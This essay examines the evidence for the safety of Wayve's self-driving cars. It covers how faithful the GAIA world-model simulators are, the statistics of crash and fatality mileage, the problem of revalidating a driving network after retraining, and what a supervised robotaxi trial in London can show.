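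*Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) describes how GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, can also replay a real sequence with the car's path altered and everything else kept consistent. *Wayve*, an unofficial online compendium about the company, calls this mode "World-on-Rails". The name suggests that other road users stay on their recorded paths. If so, they won't swerve to help the test car avoid a crash, but they also won't react to it as sensible drivers would. When the test car brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind may run into it, and the simulator will count a crash that a real driver would have avoided.

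### The GAIA models

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve first put a world model on the road in 2018. The model had 100,000 parameters and simulated the road ahead as an image of 30 by 3 pixels, which was too coarse for testing whether a car notices a cyclist. His team used the model to train a driving system by reinforcement learning, in which the system practises inside the simulation and learns from rewards.

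GAIA-1, from 2023, had nine billion parameters and learned from about 4,700 hours of British driving. It worked much like a language model, but predicted the next piece of video instead of text. The Decoder reported that its developers expected more data and computing power to improve it. Kendall was impressed by how other road users in the videos reacted to the car. *Wayve issues technical report on the first generative world model* (James, 2023) reports that he called the model "truly representative of real-world driving" and ideal for validation, but includes no comparison with road results to support this.

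GAIA-2 added footage from the United States and Germany and much finer control over the scene. Russell and colleagues measured how closely its videos resembled real ones, how naturally things moved from frame to frame, and whether road users appeared where the boxes had placed them. A safety case needs to compare how a driving network behaves in generated scenes with how the same network behaves on the road, and none of these metrics does that.

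Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025 for evaluation and validation. It has 15 billion parameters and ten times the training data. Wayve reported that in early studies its simulated tests closely mirrored real driving results, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests had fallen fivefold (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*).

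The report omits details needed to judge either result: the number of tests, the driving models compared, the measure of agreement and the share of hazardous scenes. According to the compendium's entry on GAIA-3, Wayve checks generated scenes for consistency with lidar measurements and can produce virtual versions of standard crash-avoidance tests. That entry also gives no figure for how closely the simulation agrees with real-world driving.

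The measure of agreement matters because a simulator can match road results on one measure and not on another. Suppose three versions of a driving system need one, two and three interventions per 1,000 miles on the road, and ten, twenty and thirty in simulation. The simulator ranks them correctly, so engineers can use it to choose the best version, but its estimate of the intervention rate is ten times too high. A simulator could also get the total number of failures right but their circumstances wrong, for example if all the simulated failures happened at roundabouts and all the real ones in low sun.

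The fall in rejections is even harder to interpret, because a fivefold fall could be from 50 per cent to 10 or from 5 per cent to 1. Presumably a test is rejected when the generated video has visible faults. Fewer rejections would then make testing cheaper and could make it fairer, since unusual scenes are probably the hardest to generate and the most likely to be rejected. But a clip with no visible faults can still show a cyclist braking in a way that no real cyclist would.

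### What recombined data can test

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that generated data "recombines" and magnifies real recordings but does not remove the need for them. In NVIDIA's *AV 2.0, the Next Big Wayve in Self-Driving Cars*, he gave the example of combining crowds of pedestrians with snow to make a scene that the car had never encountered. He expected such data to play a huge role in training the cars and validating their performance.

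Recombining scene elements is valuable because the number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, four times of day, six kinds of road user and ten junction layouts make 1,200 scenes, and a fleet might need years to record them all. The simulator still has to get the effects of each combination right, such as how ice changes the way people walk.

One of GAIA-2's methods shows how this can go wrong. Russell and colleagues partly covered a real recording with noise and had the model restore it as if the drive had taken place in rain, at night or in snow. The car's motion stayed the same in every version. Such clips are a fair test of whether a network can still recognise a pedestrian through falling snow, but a poor test of whether it slows down enough, because the car in the snowy version stops as quickly as it did on the original road.

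The training data also contains very few crashes for the model to recombine. GAIA-2 learned from about 25 million two-second sequences, or roughly 14,000 hours. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour, that is about 280,000 miles, over which American drivers would have about half a crash. The true number may be higher because Wayve selects its data for variety and collects some of it from dashcams. Even so, much of what the model generates after a car loses control is extrapolation from ordinary driving.

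### If a perfect simulator would solve driving

Sequoia Capital asked Kendall whether robotics still needed major research breakthroughs. He said it did, and named measurement as a key area, including an efficient simulator that "closes the real-world gap at scale". Wayve had not yet announced that GAIA-3's results closely matched those from the road.

He then endorsed a stronger idea: "If you have a perfect simulator, you've solved self driving and vice versa." He cited AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as evidence. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of a game and chooses the move that tends to lead to the best results.

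Go is unusually well suited to simulation. Its rules are short and known exactly, so a program can simulate the game without error, and both players see the whole board. AlphaGo still needed neural networks to pick out which continuations were worth exploring. A car's sensors cannot detect whether a child is standing behind a parked van, so even a perfect simulator would have to start from a guess. The "vice versa", that driving safely implies being able to simulate the road, is even more doubtful, since people drive safely without being able to picture the next ten seconds of a street in detail.

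If Kendall is nevertheless roughly right, a simulator good enough to prove the driver safe would be about as hard to build as the driver itself. Wayve could not then treat the simulator as an established tool in its safety case, and would have to prove separately that the simulator is valid.

Simulating driving well enough for testing is easier than simulating it perfectly. Engineers can decide where a cyclist goes, so the model only has to draw the rider convincingly. It can also take hours to produce a scene that the driving network must handle in a fraction of a second. The simulator can reveal a fault without being accurate in every respect. If the network turns across a simulated cyclist, engineers can repeat the turn on a test track with a dummy to check whether the fault is real.

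A pass is harder to use, because it counts as evidence only if the simulated cyclist looked and moved enough like a real one. If a network passes a million simulated tests but the simulator leaves out the danger in one scene in 1,000, the network could still fail in all of those scenes on the road. Another million tests in the same simulator would not lower that possible failure rate. Wayve can therefore use an imperfect simulator with some confidence to find faults, but with much less confidence to argue that few remain.

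The driver and the simulator may also share blind spots if they learn from the same fleet's data. GAIA-2 is linked even more closely to the driving software, because one of its inputs is a compact summary of a scene from Wayve's own driving model. If that model does not distinguish a cargo bike from an ordinary one, the summary may not either, and the variations generated from it may never test the difference. The boxes for other road users came from a detector Wayve had retrained on its own data, so anyone it missed had no box. Russell and colleagues did evaluate GAIA-2 on areas kept out of its training, which guards against memorised streets but not against a weakness common to all the data.

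In the Stanford policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) give an example of how such an error could go unnoticed. If a world model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast. The car will still score well if the developer then tests it in the same model.

### Testing the simulator

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. The older benchmarks they reviewed measure visual quality and smoothness. Newer ones test whether generated scenes obey everyday physics, and leading models still fail at basic consistency. The conclusion rests on a review of published benchmarks rather than an experiment, and a company could have better private tests. It probably doesn't stem from hostility to the technology,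 since Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, co-founded a company that builds world models.

Driving specialists have reached similar conclusions. In *DrivingGen*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacked a rigorous benchmark and that general video metrics overlook aspects of an image that matter for safety. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question how much photorealistic video improves planning.

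Scores for the driving networks themselves need similar caution. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a small camera-only model that trains in under a day on a single eight-GPU machine. In the simulator AlpaSim, it beat Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, which learned from 80,000 hours of selected driving. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether the small model is the better driver or the simulator rewards something that matters less on the road. KE:SAI also notes that earlier fully open models either used only one benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each, so a high score could partly reflect tuning to the test.

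A more direct check is to run the same test twice, once on the road and once in simulation. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, builds a "digital twin" of a real scenario and compares the simulated outcome with the real one. By pairing runs this way, engineers can see the roundabout and low-sun mismatch that equal totals would hide. But they can only pair scenes that have happened or that they can safely stage. They would still have to assume that a simulator accurate in ordinary traffic remains accurate in the moments before a crash, when they most need it to be.

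Wayve has worked on simulation validity in two projects with WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick. DriveSafeAI, a £1.9 million project led by Wayve, aimed to develop methods, tools and datasets for independent safety validation of both modular and end-to-end systems, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI*. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that validating simulators was one of the project's four themes.

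Its main published result is OASISS, a framework for assessing datasets. Engineers first check whether the training and test data cover everything the car is likely to encounter, including conditions outside its operational design domain. A car not designed for snow still needs snowy scenes in its data if it will drive in London, where it occasionally snows. They next check whether the data reflect how often each condition occurs. Finally, the developer may argue that the system is safe despite any gaps. A network can fail on a scene that its dataset covers well, so these steps alone cannot determine whether a self-driving product is safe enough for the road, although the University of Warwick announced that the framework would do so. The second check also needs care with rare hazards. A test set that matched real frequencies would contain hardly any tree crashes, so engineers have to include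 far more of them and then correct for their rarity, as in the sum above.

Zenzic's *DriveSafeSim* describes a follow-up project on the simulator itself. The project aims to demonstrate that simulation tools are credible for training and testing AI drivers at scale, and to develop a "Fidelity Assurance Framework" for measuring how faithful a simulation is across driving conditions and the vehicle's behaviour. The page gives no results yet. The first aim is worded as if the tools were already known to be credible, and the project will be more persuasive if it states in advance what result would count against GAIA-3.

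Warwick's involvement partly provides the independence that Zhang and colleagues call for. They want independent parties to define the test conditions as well as run the tests, because a buyer who relies on the vendor's simulator may be unable to tell a robust system from one that does well only in conditions the vendor chose. Until better methods exist, they want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field testing.

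## Evidence from road driving

A regulator who asks for field tests has to decide what result is good enough. Kendall gave his standard in October 2022, when he promised British MPs that Wayve's cars would be at least as safe as "a careful and competent human driver".

### The careful and competent driver

Kendall's wording followed a nearly identical test that the government had proposed that August, and he wanted Parliament to legislate quickly. He told the House of Commons Transport Committee that without regulation nobody would know "what safe is", and other companies might deploy cars that Wayve would consider unsafe. He did not give a number for the test. Newman, sitting beside him, gave a long answer praising the official plans for building safety into the design instead of "setting a number at the end", and Kendall said he fully agreed with the answer.

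In *Self-driving vehicles* (2023), MPs on the House of Commons Transport Committee called this test "too weak and too vague" and asked for a clearer and more demanding one. Parliament kept it anyway. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads become safer than they would otherwise be. Officials must take these principles into account when they decide whether a car counts as self-driving.

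Whether the test is weak depends on who counts as a careful driver. The average driver is a poor stand-in, because the average includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers. Suppose these drivers cover 10 per cent of all miles and cause half of all deaths (invented figures). Everyone else would cause the other half over 90 per cent of the miles, so their death rate per mile would be about 56 per cent of the average. A car that only matched the average would be nearly twice as deadly as a careful driver. Most comparisons still use all drivers, because crash statistics rarely separate out the careful ones.

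The phrase can also apply to a single manoeuvre. British courts judge careless driving by asking what a competent and careful driver would have done at that moment. A car that met this standard on average, by causing fewer deaths per mile than careful drivers do, could still occasionally fail it by turning across a cyclist whom any careful driver would have seen.

Kendall told the MPs that Wayve was developing cars whose passengers would not be liable for the driving. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had recommended removing criminal responsibility from the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. They also wanted companies to be criminally responsible for misrepresenting or withholding safety information. This matters for the evidence because much of a safety case comes from the developer's own tests, so sceptics have to trust the developer to include the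 bad results. The MPs added that access to data should take priority over commercial confidentiality.

### Safety, utility and flow

Kendall told Sequoia Capital in 2025 that Wayve divides driving performance into three parts. Safety covers safety-critical behaviour, utility covers navigation and the meaning of signs and road rules, and flow covers how smooth and enjoyable the ride is. Wayve's cars had driven in over 500 cities that year, and Kendall said that the figures for safety and flow were "almost uniform" in every country.

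Utility was harder to transfer to new countries. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, the model needed hundreds of hours of American data to come within 10 per cent of the company's best performance. It needed much less data for Germany because it had already learned to drive on the right, though it had to learn that, unlike in America, turning right at a red light is illegal there.

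Kendall gave no collision or takeover rates in the interview, and he did not say what the 10 per cent measured. If Wayve's best model needed one takeover per 1,000 miles, a result 10 per cent worse would be 1.1 takeovers, a negligible difference. If the best model handled 99 per cent of junctions correctly, a score 10 per cent lower would be about 89 per cent, with about eleven times as many failures.

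The line between utility errors and safety errors also needs a definition. A car that turns right on red in Berlin breaks a road rule and also drives towards pedestrians who have a green light. If Wayve counts this only as a utility error, its safety figures will look more uniform than its driving.

Uniform figures across countries can't be measuring crashes unless the mileage is very large. Wayve had tested in 70 countries by September 2026, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026). Suppose it drove 10,000 miles in each. At ten times the American rate of one crash per 535,000 miles, a car would still complete 10,000 miles without a crash about five times in six. Most countries would therefore record zero crashes whether the car was dangerous or safe. So the figures presumably track more common events, such as hard braking or passing too close, and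 their value depends on how well those events predict crashes.

### Three hundred million miles

The mileage needed to show that a car rarely kills anyone follows from a short calculation. If fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−λn)

If fatal crashes occur at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one falls to 5 per cent when λn = ln 20, or about 3. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one fatal crash with more than 95 per cent probability, so after n miles without one, testers can give 3/n as the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. To show at that confidence level that a system matches a human rate of one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American figure, they need about 300 million miles without a death. Britain's rate is about half as high, which doubles the distance.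 Matching the invented careful driver described above, instead of the average American, would take 540 million miles.

A car twice as safe as the benchmark can easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 fatal crashes in 300 million miles, with only a 22 per cent chance of having none. After one fatal crash, the developer would need about 474 million miles in total to make the same claim.

Crashes are more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes far less driving. Showing that a system matches a rate of one crash per 535,000 miles takes about 1.6 million miles without a crash. The developer must then assume that deaths fall in proportion to crashes, which is doubtful for a learned driver. A network never gets tired or looks at a phone, so it may avoid many of the minor crashes that people have. But it may also, very occasionally, fail to respond to a cyclist at all.

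### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo is the obvious comparison because its cars carry the public with nobody at the wheel. Its record of well over 100 million driverless miles is little evidence about deaths by itself, since American drivers cause an average of only about one death per 100 million miles.

Waymo's record is much more informative about serious injuries. Suppose Waymo had 2 serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. These figures are invented, but they are close to the ratio Waymo reported, which was less than one to ten. The 95 per cent upper bound on Waymo's expected number is then about 6.3, still less than a third of the human figure. That would satisfy even the stricter reading of "careful and competent", in which careful people have 56 per cent of the average rate.

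Comparing a driving system's crash rate with that of human drivers is informative only if the human figure comes from similar roads and uses the same definition of a crash. People also leave many minor crashes unreported. This is one reason to give more weight to serious injuries, which are harder to overlook.

The result may not carry over to other cities. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that operators base their safety claims on studies in US cities, and the committee's members remained unconvinced that those claims will hold on London's roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there, had questioned the operators' claims before the committee. Its members had also heard about cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres. A car that stops suddenly in a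 bus lane can endanger a cyclist who has to swerve round it, but the incident may never appear in a table of serious injuries.

The evidence is even less direct for Wayve, because Waymo's cars also rely on a separate checking layer, the kind of addition that Kendall doubts.

### Old miles and a new model

Waymo's total covers many versions of its software, as any developer's would. This is a serious problem for an end-to-end network because retraining can change any of the weights, so each retrained model is, strictly speaking, a new system.

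If twelve monthly versions each drive 25 million miles without a fatal crash, the combined 300 million miles limit their average rate to at most one death per 100 million miles. The newest version's own 25 million miles are consistent with a rate of up to 12 per 100 million. The pooled figure would not reveal a bad twelfth version if the first eleven were excellent.

To count the older miles, engineers have to assume a limit on how much worse a retrained model could be. If the new version's rate is at most r times the old one's, the bound becomes 3r/n. Setting r to 1 assumes that retraining never makes the car more dangerous. If each update could raise the rate by up to 10 per cent, then after twelve monthly updates r is 1.1 to the power of 12, or about 3.1, and a mile from a year ago counts for about a third of a new one.

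Engineers cannot work out r from the mileage. They can run both versions through the same recorded and simulated scenes, and drive the new one long enough to compare hard braking and takeovers. These checks will catch faults in situations that somebody thought to include, but they may miss, for example, a slight change in how the car approaches a zebra crossing in the rain, caused by extra training on cargo bikes.

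Newman was as frank about quick revalidation as Hawke and colleagues had been. He told the MPs that he wanted the lesson from an incident in Copenhagen to reach cars in Cape Town within 12 hours, and that the technology to assure such rapid updates still had to be invented. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Kendall listed finding regressions quickly as one of the research problems in measurement. He also mentioned "safety licensing" before Wayve puts a model on the road, but did not say what a model has to pass.

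The same difficulty arises when evidence from one car is applied to another. Wayve trains one large base model, which Kendall said takes more than 99 per cent of the cost, time and effort, and then specialises it for each customer's sensors and chips. Some of its cars use only cameras, while others add radar and lidar. Miles driven by a Ford in London are therefore evidence that a Nissan in Tokyo is safe only if specialising the model did not make its driving worse, which is again an assumption about r.

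### London rides with a driver

The London rides with Uber began on 3 September 2026. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) reports that there were 12 cars at the launch. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had approved up to 15 for a one-year supervised trial. The cars can go anywhere in London except its airports.

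A trained, licensed driver sits at the wheel on every trip. Popa (2026) explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which means the driver must stay ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout. Wayve and Uber could have applied under the Automated Passenger Services permit scheme, which has allowed driverless trials since 15 May, when Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act came into force. Operators apply to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency for the permit, and TfL must also consent to a taxi-like service in London. By early September, no operator had completed the first stage in London.

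Popa said the cars had a human driver for legal rather than technical reasons. That is true of these 12 cars, but it does not show that the software is ready to drive without one. Kendall told the MPs in 2022 that Wayve's cars could not manage without a safety operator in all scenarios, and that they would need one "for the next couple of years". The London launch did not test the software against his threshold, because a private hire licence does not require the software to drive alone.

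Regulation has also been slow. The government had promised robotaxi services by spring 2026, but in October TfL still had no date for publishing its guidance on consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to take over the permits. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the London rides still had licensed drivers on 1 November. The government plans to implement the wider framework of the Act in the second half of 2027.

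Wayve also planned to start a trial service in Tokyo by the end of 2026. Holloway (2026) reports in *Uber taps Hinomaru Kotsu to run Tokyo robotaxi pilot fleet* that Uber has chosen Hinomaru Kotsu to run the depots and charging there. The Nissan and Mercedes-Benz production cars are due later. In June, Wayve announced that its system would drive Stellantis robotaxis on Uber's network, according to the Claims Journal report.

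### What supervised miles can show

If all 15 permitted London cars drove 50,000 miles each in a year, they would cover 750,000 miles. At that rate, they would take 400 years to reach 300 million miles. Even a year without a crash would give an upper bound on their crash rate of one per 250,000 miles, which is higher than the American average.

The main problem, which more cars would not solve, is that a crash record under supervision measures the combined performance of the software and the human driver. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 10,000 miles, and the driver prevents 99% of those crashes. The service would then have one crash per million miles, a better record than the average American driver's, even though the software alone would crash more than 50 times as often as that driver.

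Engineers can learn more about the software from takeovers. At one per 1,000 miles (an invented rate), the London cars would produce about 750 in a year, enough to estimate the takeover rate to within about 7 per cent. But someone has to judge how many of these would have ended in a crash if the human had done nothing. If one in 50 would have, the software would crash once every 50,000 miles. If one in 500 would have, it would crash once every 500,000 miles, which is close to the human average. Driving more miles would do little to narrow this tenfold range, because the uncertainty comes from judging each takeover. Engineers can replay the takeovers in simulation to help them judge, if the simulated road users behave realistically.

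The takeover rate also depends on the person supervising the car. A driver who is legally responsible for the car and has a paying passenger in the back will probably intervene early, sometimes when it isn't necessary. After weeks of uneventful trips, the same driver may watch less closely and miss an error. Two models can therefore have different takeover rates because their drivers differ, and a falling rate can mean that the software has improved or that drivers trust it more.

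Supervised driving is much better evidence about ordinary traffic. It shows how often different situations occur, which simulation does not, and it turns up scenes nobody thought to simulate. Developers can also measure utility and flow directly, since wrong turns and jerky stops are common enough to count and usually harmless enough to let happen.

Production cars could accumulate the miles quickly. A hundred thousand cars each driving 10,000 miles a year would cover a billion miles in a year and pass 300 million in under four months. But if Wayve's first production systems need an attentive person at the wheel, the supervisors will be ordinary owners without a safety operator's training. The record would then reflect both the software's errors and the owners' attentiveness, which would vary much more than that of trained operators.

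Some parts of driverless operation rarely occur while a human is in the driver's seat. When a supervised car cannot continue, its driver takes the wheel, but an empty car has to detect the problem, find a safe place to stop and wait for help. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard of disjointed encounters between driverless cars and emergency services, but no convincing plan for helping a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 London adults that Nordqvist cites, 42 per cent opposed autonomous passenger vehicles and 29 per cent supported them, and the most common worry was how the cars would respond to emergencies and the unexpected. To gather evidence on those responses, Wayve would have to stage such situations or run a small trial with nobody at the wheel.
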